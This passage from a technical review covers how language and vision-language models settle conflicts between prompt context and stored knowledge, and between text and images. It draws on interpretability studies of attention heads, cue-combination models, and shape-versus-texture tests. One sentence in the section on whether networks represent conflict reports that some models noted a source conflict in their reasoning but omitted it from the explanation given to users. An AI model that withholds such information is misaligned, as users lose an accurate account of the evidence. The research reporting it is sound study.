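Most of these studies use language models to grade answers or label documents, which limits the precision of their results. In Cattan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades matched human decisions on 89 of 100 answers. That agreement is high enough to trust the rise from 36% to 88% on conflicting opinions, but not a difference of two or three points between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded its own answers. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5 graded products that included GPT-5, and its decisions about whether a source supported a statement correlated with human decisions at only 0.62.

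Model-generated labels can also make a test easier than the real task. Wan and colleagues kept a page only if two models agreed on which side it took and the model they were testing read it the same way. This probably removed many pages with mixed evidence, the ones most likely to confuse a model. Liu and colleagues reused these labels to test ConflictScore, so its 92% accuracy on real pages partly measures agreement between newer and older models. When the labels indicated no conflict, ConflictScore still reported a conflict in 16% of cases, compared with 0% to 6% in the other datasets. Some of these conflicts may have been real and the labels wrong, since bad labels caused 28 of the 50 errors the researchers examined across all the datasets.

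The study has no human comparison, and better judges would not provide one. Cattan and colleagues based their expected answers on how they thought a person would typically respond, but didn't ask people to answer the questions from the same search results. The 36% score therefore measures how often the model met the researchers' standard, which people might also fail to meet.

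## Inside the network: which components settle a conflict

Prompt experiments and tests with real web pages show which answer a model gives, but not how the network produced it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can trace both answers through the network and alter individual parts to see whether the answer changes. A typical test prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", which the model can complete with "Rome" from the prompt or "Paris" from parametric memory.

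### Reading the layers and changing them

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list twice. First, the layer's attention heads copy information from earlier positions, for example from "Rome" to the final "is". Then a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

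The logit lens applies this last matrix early, to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. With invented numbers for a model of 24 layers, the result might look like this:

| Read after | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Log-odds of "Rome" over "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer 16 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 24 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 |

"Rome" overtakes "Paris" somewhere between layers 8 and 16. Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the output of a single head. A head that adds 1.2 to the score for "Rome" and 0.1 to the score for "Paris" shifts the log-odds by 1.1 towards "Rome".

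Such readings show only that a component's output correlates with an answer. To find out whether the component causes the answer, researchers must change it and run the rest of the network again. They can knock it out by setting its output to zero. If nothing else changed, knocking out the head above would lower the final log-odds from 2.0 to 0.9, but later layers receive different input and may offset the drop or add to it. Researchers can also scale a head's output or its attention to a particular word.

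In patching, researchers replace a component's output with its output from another run. For the France example, they would first run the model on "The capital of France is" alone and save the head's output at the last word. They would then run the full prompt, replace the head's output at the last word with the saved one, and let the later layers continue. If "Paris" becomes more probable, the head's response to the false sentence was pushing the model towards "Rome".

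### Heads for memory and heads for context

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, reached its answers by cutting the connection between the last position and one part of the prompt at a time. In the early to middle layers, the model depended first on the relation in the question ("capital of") and then on its subject ("France"). Information about the answer reached the last position in the middle to late layers. When the prompt falsely stated that the capital of France was Rome and the model still answered "Paris", cutting the connection to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while cutting the connection to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore helped both answers, because it contained "Rome" and its mention of France helped the model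 recall "Paris".

In the later layers, the researchers found attention heads that support the remembered answer (memory heads) and others that support the answer in the prompt (context heads). Removing selected context heads from eight models raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

A single attention head can strongly affect whether a model answers from context or from memory. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) selected one memory head from the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open research model, and multiplied its output by −0.7. Across 62,992 prompts that paired countries with wrong capitals, context answers rose from 26% to 86% and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. These figures probably overstate the head's normal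 role, because a negative factor reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it, so a head that made "Paris" more likely now makes it less likely. Strengthening the head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%.

The head also did not control the choice between memory and context for every subject. Its weights mainly promoted geographical words. On facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, the same change reduced both answers from memory and answers from context.

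### Recalling facts or suppressing copies

A head can also favour the remembered answer without recalling it, by lowering the score of the false word in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false word in 96% of cases. Two of its 144 heads supplied about 70% of all the attention heads' support for the true answer, but they attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, and did little to raise the score for "Apple". In the France example, such a head would lower the score for "Rome" and leave the score for "Paris" much as it was.

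Knocking out both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to about 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, multiplying the attention of three heads in the same way raised it from 30% to about 50%.

The result doesn't show whether these heads respond to falsehood or suppress any repetition. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replicated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, then put the true word in the first sentence, making the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads responded only to falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm. But when they multiplied the attention by ten, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in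 general, which helps the model answer from memory only when the prompt is wrong.

The original prompts obscured this because many of them contained the answer. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the true answer was part of the subject, as "Apple" is in "Apple A5". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small answered correctly on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. Much of the apparent recall may have been copying from the subject. Pythia-6.9B did better without such hints, rising from about 30% to about 40%.

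Changing random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect at moderate strengths, so the original study had found heads that influence the answer, but it had misjudged their function. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, which remains unclear until someone tests the component on a prompt where the competing explanations predict different results.

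A second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small. Without the false sentence, the model's top completion was the true answer for only 5,179 of them, so nearly half didn't contradict something the model could reliably recall. The main findings held after the researchers selected the prompts again.

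### Heads that switch sides

These studies mostly tested a model's memory against one short false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared the effect of such a sentence with that of a fluent passage supporting the same false answer. They disabled attention heads one at a time in Gemma, a small open model from Google, on questions about capital cities. For the four heads that most supported memory against a single sentence, the table shows how disabling each one changed the probability of each answer, in percentage points.

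| Head removed | Context answer, one false sentence | Context answer, false passage | Memory answer, one false sentence | Memory answer, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

The last two heads supported memory when the context was a sentence but supported the context when it was a passage. Li and colleagues call this a superposition of memory and context, meaning that one head carries both and its input determines which it promotes. A label such as "memory head" is therefore accurate only for the kind of prompt researchers used to identify the head.

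Dependence on input also explains why the effects of removing several heads don't simply add together. When the model read a false passage, removing the head with the largest individual effect raised the probability of the memory answer from 3% to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it only to 14%, although removing any one of them alone had also raised it. Changing an early head changes what later heads receive, and they may then act differently.

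The attention heads involved in conflicts also do other work, so removing them can make a model worse at ordinary questions. Li and colleagues tested Jin and colleagues' pruning method, which permanently removes heads, on one model. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 42% when the model was given a false passage, but fell from 78% to 61% on questions with no contradiction.

The subject matter can also change a head's role. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that supported the copied answer when the answer was a place, but the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so an analysis of the whole dataset would have missed it.

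### Wording, size and the late layers

If heads change roles with the prompt, small changes in wording should sometimes change the outcome. *Memory vs. Context?* repeats the capital-city experiment of Yu and colleagues on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the standard question-and-answer wording, Qwen3-14B never favoured the memory answer. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of France is" or the equivalent for another country, it favoured the memory answer 95% of the time.

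Irrelevant text had large effects too. A short passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model. On average, larger models relied more on memory. Models also tended to keep the memory answer for countries that people write about often, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

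In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly under the logit lens only in the second half of the network. The study did not intervene on any heads, so it can't show whether the same heads settle the conflict under both wordings.

### Two answers stored in the weights

When the contradiction is in the training data, the prompt contains no false word for the model to copy or suppress. *Where Knowledge Collides* examines this case in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, trained further on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that named different universities or employers. A comparison version of each model learned only one biography per person.

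The logit lens showed both versions of GPT-2 XL becoming more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the comparison model continued to become more certain, while the model with conflicting biographies became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. The conflict may arise before layer 40, because the logit lens detects information only once the output matrix can convert it into words.

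The researchers then patched outputs from the comparison model into the conflicted one and counted how often its answer switched to the version the comparison model had learned. They repeated the test with contradictory statements about real people and events.

| What the researchers patched | Invented people | Real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The attention block of the best single layer | 21–67% | 14–43% |
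| 30 heads from any layer, chosen for each case | 68–98% | 35–61% |
| Heads that ranked highly in at least half of all cases | 5–52% | 3–29% |

The low figures in the last row suggest that no common set of heads resolves conflicts, and that different facts reach the output through different heads. The figures are not conclusive, because the selection was simple and left only five heads in GPT-2 XL. The experiment also left largely unexamined the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts.

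### Images that contradict common knowledge

The role of feed-forward blocks is clearer in work on images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two vision-language models absurd pictures with text to complete, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% from the text alone. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%.

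According to the logit lens, attention blocks tended to support the answer in the image, while feed-forward blocks tended to support common knowledge. Both tendencies were strongest near the end of the network. The 20 heads that most favoured the image directed about 60% of their attention to it, compared with an average of 22% across all heads.

The researchers then weakened these heads' attention to the image and made 20 heads that favoured common knowledge attend more strongly to the text. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised the share of answers that followed common knowledge from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%, while changing 100 random heads made little difference. Blanking out the parts of the image that the image-favouring heads attended to most also restored the common-knowledge answer in many cases.

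These tests show that attention heads carry the image's influence to the answer. The finding about feed-forward blocks rests on the logit lens alone, because the researchers changed only attention and the image. It is therefore a correlation, although it fits what is known about where models store facts.

### Whether the network represents the conflict itself

The best evidence that a network can hold both answers while giving only one comes from tests that put worked examples in the prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models a few solved puzzles and asked them to solve another by the same rule. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation "?" stood for. Most examples might use addition (4 ? 1 = 5), while one corrupted example uses multiplication (3 ? 2 = 6).

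One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and still lowered it when seven other examples were correct. When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. The models were therefore adopting the minority rule, not just making more random mistakes.

To look for the rules inside the network, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a given piece of information in the residual stream. When all the examples agreed, the probes detected only the correct rule. With one corrupted example, they detected both the correct rule and the corrupted one, most prominently in the early to middle layers. The logit lens showed almost nothing in those layers. Only in late layers did it detect the rules, with the correct rule reaching a probability of 39% and the corrupted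 one 22%, compared with 53% and 0% when all the examples agreed. A single answer from the model would not show that the corrupted rule had a 22% probability.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Jiao and colleagues also disabled two groups of attention heads. The first group, mostly in early to middle layers, attended heavily to particular examples and reacted strongly when those examples were wrong. The second, in late layers, supported the correct rule less when a corrupted example appeared. Removing five to ten heads from either group improved accuracy by up to about 11% in relative terms, whereas removing random heads lowered it. In Qwen3-4B the gain was only about 2%, so other components probably play a large part in settling the conflict.

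The probes detected each rule but not the contradiction between them. A network could represent both "add" and "multiply" in the same way while processing a prompt about two unrelated puzzles. To find a representation of the conflict itself, researchers would have to train a probe to separate contradictory prompts from consistent ones that mention the same answers, then test it on prompts about new subjects. They would also need to show that altering what the probe detects changes how often the model's answers mention a disagreement.

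In the image experiments, weakening the image-favouring heads had no effect on an ordinary test of whether an object appears in a picture, although removing the picture reduced accuracy to chance. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the network uses these heads specifically for conflicts. However, other heads may supply enough visual information to answer a yes-or-no question about an object, in which case the result doesn't show that any head detects a disagreement.

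Uncertainty is also a poor sign of conflict, because a model may split its probability between two universities when it has learned both or when it has learned neither well. Models' written reasoning gives clearer evidence that they can register a disagreement. Luo and colleagues found that some models noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user.

### From small open models to larger ones

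Researchers ran all these interventions on open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the findings about particular heads hold less well even within that range. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found a single head that strongly supported the copied answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Heads were much less specialised than in GPT-2 small or Pythia-6.9B. Llama also differs from the older models in design and training data, so size may not be the reason.

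The finding that models settle conflicts in their late layers has broader support. Studies report it for false sentences, conflicting biographies, worked examples and images, and the logit lens shows it in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Part of this agreement may come from the method, since the logit lens is least reliable in early layers.

Only the companies that build closed frontier models can run these tests on them. Most of the experiments also examine only the first word or few words of an answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and each becomes part of the context for the next. The model could settle a conflict gradually in that text, so an analysis of the answer alone would show only that the model copied its own conclusion.

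## Text against image: weighting sources by reliability

Some studies find that vision-language models follow the text when a text and a picture support different answers, and others find that they follow the picture. Most of these studies count how often models follow each source, which can't show why they follow it.

### The dispute over text dominance

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each image with a false text and warned the models that the text might be wrong. Their text preference ratio is the number of answers that match the text, divided by the number that match either source. It covers only questions that a model answers differently when given only the text than when given only the image.

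On everyday photographs with false descriptions, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83% for Claude Haiku. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% without the descriptions to 29% with them. Deng and colleagues called this pattern "blind faith in text" and suggested that it comes from training, because these models are built on language models trained mostly on text alone.

However, the ratio varied widely between models and tasks. It was 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet on the same photographs. GPT-4o's ratio ranged from under 1% when it identified a web page's brand to 49% on mathematical problems. Placing the text before the image raised the ratio in the one model tested for this.

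In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found the opposite preference. They paired pictures with wrong captions and asked four models to report either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the picture. Deng and colleagues did not include a caption-reporting task.

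*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of its 1,000 items combined a sentence, an image and a recording about three different subjects, and it asked the models what the example was "mainly about". Eight models chose the image's subject more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's subject in 7%. But no fact was in dispute, and a person shown a photograph with a one-line sentence might also say that the example was mainly about the photograph's subject.

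### Stronger evidence or heavier weighting

If a model follows the text on 80 out of 100 questions where the text and image conflict, the text may have been easier to interpret, or the model may give text more weight than an equally clear image. Selecting questions that the model can answer from either source alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model may be nearly certain of its answer from one source and barely favour its answer from the other.

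Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, varied the difficulty of each source separately. The image might show a large red square or a small, partly hidden one. The text might say that the square is blue or that it shares its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings. For each source alone, they measured the entropy of the model's answer, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads. They then calculated

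relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) / (text entropy + image entropy).

If the entropy is 0.4 for the text and 1.2 for the image, the text's relative uncertainty is −1, so the model is more certain about the text. All six models followed the text less often as its relative uncertainty rose. A model's balance point is the relative uncertainty at which it follows each source half the time. A balance point below zero indicates a preference for images, because the model must be more certain about the text than the image to follow both equally often.

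Ranking the models by how often they followed the image would have put two of them in the wrong order. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because the images in this dataset were easier for it relative to the text. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and therefore the stronger preference for images.

### A rule with two weights

A model could produce these gradual shifts by blending the two sources or by always following the one it is more certain about. To find out which, Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to 32 pixels, and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from 0% to 100%, giving 36 conditions per question. They tested four small open-weight models.

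They describe a model's preference with the formula

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀.

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer when the model has both sources, so a positive value favours the text. The prior, π₀, is the log-odds when the model has only the question. The text's evidence, e_T, is how far the text alone moves the log-odds from the prior, and e_V is the same quantity for the image, normally negative. Only the weights β_T and β_V are fitted, separately for each model and dataset. A weight of 1 means that a source moves the log-odds equally far with or without the other source. If both weights are 1, the formula is the ideal rule for combining independent evidence.

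One question asks for the colour of a traffic light that is green in the image and red in the passage. The table applies Qwen3.5-4B's average values for real-world scenes, without blur or replaced words, to this question. The probabilities compare only the answers "green" and "red".

| What the model has | Log-odds of "red" over "green" | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.10 | 47% |
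| Question and passage | 4.67 | 99% |
| Question and image | −1.75 | 15% |

The passage's evidence is 4.67 − (−0.10) = 4.77, and the image's is −1.75 − (−0.10) = −1.65. The fitted weights are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, so

s = 0.477 × 4.77 + 0.707 × (−1.65) − 0.10 ≈ 1.0,

which gives "red" a probability of 73%. If blur removed all the image's evidence, the prediction would rise to 90%. If replacing words reduced the passage's evidence to 2, it would fall to 42%, and "green" would win.

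### How well the rule predicts

The researchers fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which they had degraded at most one source. They then used those weights to predict the results in the other 25, in which they had degraded both, on questions they had kept out of the fitting. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

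| Model | Follow the more certain source | Add evidence with both weights at 1 | Add evidence with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The winner-take-all rule in the first column fits much worse than the fitted weights, which is good evidence that the models blend the sources. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image's evidence improves R² by at most 0.001.

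Barua and colleagues also tested the weights on other kinds of damage. They blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to stay fluent but give less and less support for their answer. The old weights predicted the new results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² lower by at most 0.021. Larger versions of three of the models gave similar results, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87.

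Gemma3's lower score may partly reflect how the researchers measured its preferences. The smaller version gave very different probabilities to "No" and "no", so they had to start its answers with a fixed phrase. For all four models, the log-odds compare two answers supplied by the researchers, not answers the models wrote themselves. When the models reasoned in writing and then chose between the two answers, their choice matched the sign of s in 75% to 82% of cases, excluding those where swapping the answer letters changed the choice.

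### Following the text while favouring the image

In the traffic-light example, Qwen3.5-4B gives the image about 1.5 times as much weight as the text but still answers "red", because the passage supplies 2.9 times as much evidence. If both weights were 1, "red" would have a probability of 95%. The same model's results on all three datasets show that the balance between text and image can change while their relative weights stay nearly constant.

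| Dataset | Text evidence / image evidence | Text weight / image weight | Text influence / image influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

The last column is the product of the other two, and a value above 1 means the text has more influence than the image. A study that counted how often each source won on documents could therefore conclude that the model favors images, while one using real-world scenes would conclude that it favors text.

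For all four models, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image. This is unsurprising, since the passages state their answers outright, while the model has to interpret the image. Barua and colleagues therefore attribute "blind faith in text" largely to stronger textual evidence. They took 2,000 of their questions from Deng and colleagues' benchmark but tested different models, so their explanation is plausible but not established for the models Deng and colleagues tested.

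Some models give text more weight than its reliability justifies. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text about 1.4 times as much weight as it gave images, for both photographs and real-world scenes. The figure for real-world scenes is uncertain, because it fell to 1.1 when the researchers fitted the weights to averages instead of individual questions.

### Biases in human observers

People also depart from the ideal weights. *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (Meijer, Veselič and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 36 people judged the position of a brief blob of light and a burst of noise. The researchers adjusted the blob's size until each person could locate the light about as precisely as the sound. An ideal observer weights each signal by the inverse of its variance, so it would give the two roughly equal weight. The participants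 gave sight significantly more weight, although combining the signals improved their precision about as much as the theory predicts.

An influential earlier experiment found that participants weighted sight and hearing ideally, but they had trained extensively at locating sounds, which may have taught them to trust their hearing. One proposed explanation for the bias towards sight is that vision is usually the better guide to position in everyday life.

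Expressing the image's weight as a share of the total puts the models' weights on a similar scale. An unbiased observer would give the image 50%.

| Model | Image's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60–64% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 61–64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 44–51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41–48% |

Two of the four models thus have a visual bias, as the human participants did. The comparison is approximate because the people weighed sight against hearing, not pictures against text, and reported a position instead of choosing between two answers.

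In *Cue Integration in Categorical Tasks* (Bejjanki, Clayards and colleagues, 2011), eight people watched a synthetic face, listened to a voice and decided whether the syllable was "ba" or "da". As the researchers blurred the face, participants gave it less weight, but the weight fell less than the precision of their sight alone predicted. Speakers differ in how they form the same syllable, and blur doesn't change that variation. An ideal observer who accounted for it would also adjust less, so the participants' smaller adjustment may not be a mistake. An apparent bias can therefore mean that the researchers' model of an ideal observer leaves out a relevant factor.

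Researchers also dispute the benefit of combining signals. Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) found in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* that combining sight and sound improved people's judgements of position and rhythm less than the ideal rule predicts.

### BayesBench: estimating lengths, distances and durations

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on a benchmark called BayesBench. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For the first three tasks, the models received a text version, an image or both. The two versions describe the same stimulus, so any disagreement comes from the model's errors in reading them.

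BayesBench scores models on accuracy, efficiency and consistency. Accuracy compares a model's error with the error from always guessing the middle of the range. Efficiency compares the model's error when it is given both text and image with the error that would result from ideally weighting its separate text and image estimates.

The Bayesian consistency score measures whether a model adjusts in the right direction when conditions change. An ideal observer relies more on expectations formed from earlier trials when the current stimulus is less clear or when it has more information about those trials. The researchers made five such changes, including blurring the images and showing more previous trials. For each change, they estimated the weight the model gave its expectations, then added a point if that weight rose or stayed the same and subtracted one if it fell. A model that nearly ignored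 the stimulus scored zero. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

| Model | Consistency score, all three tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 |

GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency score but combined text and images inefficiently, most clearly in the winding-path task. In that task, the model's error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle gives an error of 1. The researchers could not fully switch off the model's reasoning, which they credit for its near-perfect use of the long written description.

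Near-perfect text leaves almost no room for the image. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the ideal weight for the image is

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.01² + 1/0.2²) = 25 / 10,025,

or about 0.25%. Even a weight of 10% would roughly double the error compared with using the text alone. GPT-5 Mini continued to let the image influence its answers, so adding the image made a nearly perfect estimate worse. The consistency score doesn't detect this, because it measures the balance between the stimulus and earlier experience, not between text and image. It also counts only the direction of each adjustment, so a tiny change earns as much as a large one.

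When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick did better than ideal linear weighting of its separate estimates predicted. A flexible statistical model reproduced its combined answers better than any weighted average did, which suggests that Maverick combined the sources in a more complicated way. In Barua and colleagues' experiments, however, a similar flexible model improved R² by at most 0.015 over the simple rule.

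Ma and colleagues also collected estimates from people through a website. The strongest models were about as accurate as these participants, or more so. Both groups' answers can drift towards the middle of the range, as happens when an observer relies partly on expectations. But the researchers report no human scores for efficiency or consistency, so their data don't show whether people would have ignored the image when the text was nearly perfect.

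### Similar behaviour and similar mechanisms

Different processes can produce the same average behaviour. Meijer and colleagues point out that someone who relies on sight in 60% of trials and hearing in the other 40% gives the same average position estimate as someone who blends the two in those proportions every time. However, only the blended estimates are less variable than those from either sense alone. Similarly, the poor fit of the winner-take-all rule excludes one way models might choose between sources, but many others remain.

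The additive rule may come partly from how transformers work. Their components all add to the residual stream, so contributions from text and image might roughly add up without the network ever estimating how reliable each source is. Barua and colleagues describe what the models compute but not which components do it, and Ma and colleagues also call their analysis behavioural.

Studies of the models' internal workings suggest a less orderly process than a weighted average. Zhang and colleagues found that when relative uncertainty was close to a model's balance point, the leading answer switched back and forth between the text's answer and the image's across layers. Hua and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that promote whichever source the question asks about. Multiplying one such head's output by ten improved the model's answers on nearly every dataset.

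Hua and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish matching pictures and captions from mismatched ones. On the dataset they report, the probes' accuracy approached 100% in the final layers. The probes detected the mismatch itself, not just the two answers, although the models may not use this information.

The difference in mechanism could matter when the two sources are unrelated. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2015), a flash pulled the perceived position of a sound less when the two were 20 degrees apart than when they were 13 degrees apart, as the causal inference model predicts. The two-weight rule has no term for the discrepancy between sources. It would give a clear, fluent passage about one street full influence even if the passage were attached to a photograph of another, because the passage would be just as convincing when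 measured alone. A person might notice the mismatch and disregard the passage. Barua and colleagues varied the clarity of the sources but not whether they plausibly described the same scene, so their results don't show what a model would do with such a mismatch.

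## Shape against texture and word against colour: people and models on the same conflicts

Experimenters can show people and models the same image with conflicting cues, which allows a more direct comparison than separate experiments on each.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues built their test images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or rows of bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study recognised. They combined these into 1,280 images in 16 categories with a style-transfer program, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. In 80 of these images, shape and texture came from the same category, so they analysed only the other 1,200.

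Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The models were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. They had learned the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the researchers mapped these labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

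The study's main measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network names the shape on 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 530 and something else on 520. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22%, because the calculation excludes the 520 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' shape biases ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had one of 22.1%. The researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' preference depended on their training data. After the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to 81%.

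### Problems with the images and the measure

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in this design. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of shape, so a "chair texture" included recognisable parts of chairs. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered a larger area. The icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have steered their answers towards shape.

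*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides separate evidence for the second flaw. It reports that removing background texture raises networks' shape-bias scores, although the shape stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias in CNNs when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

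Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They scrambled shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothed texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour. Twenty people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

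| | Shape scrambled, 3 × 3 grid | Shape scrambled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, the small parts and contours that the finer grid destroys. However, the columns are hard to compare with one another because the manipulations were not equally strong. The researchers measured this on ImageNet pictures and found that nearly the same smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, and there the older finding partly holds. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy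 and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in the original conflict images. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. Many of the textures were therefore ambiguous even to people.

They also criticise the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores 80%, the same as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The score also depends on which labels are permitted. When CNNs could use all their labels, they correctly named the shape on an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%, which implies a shape bias of about 16%. With a short list of labels, the same networks averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture on the same images, which implies a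 shape bias of about 40%.

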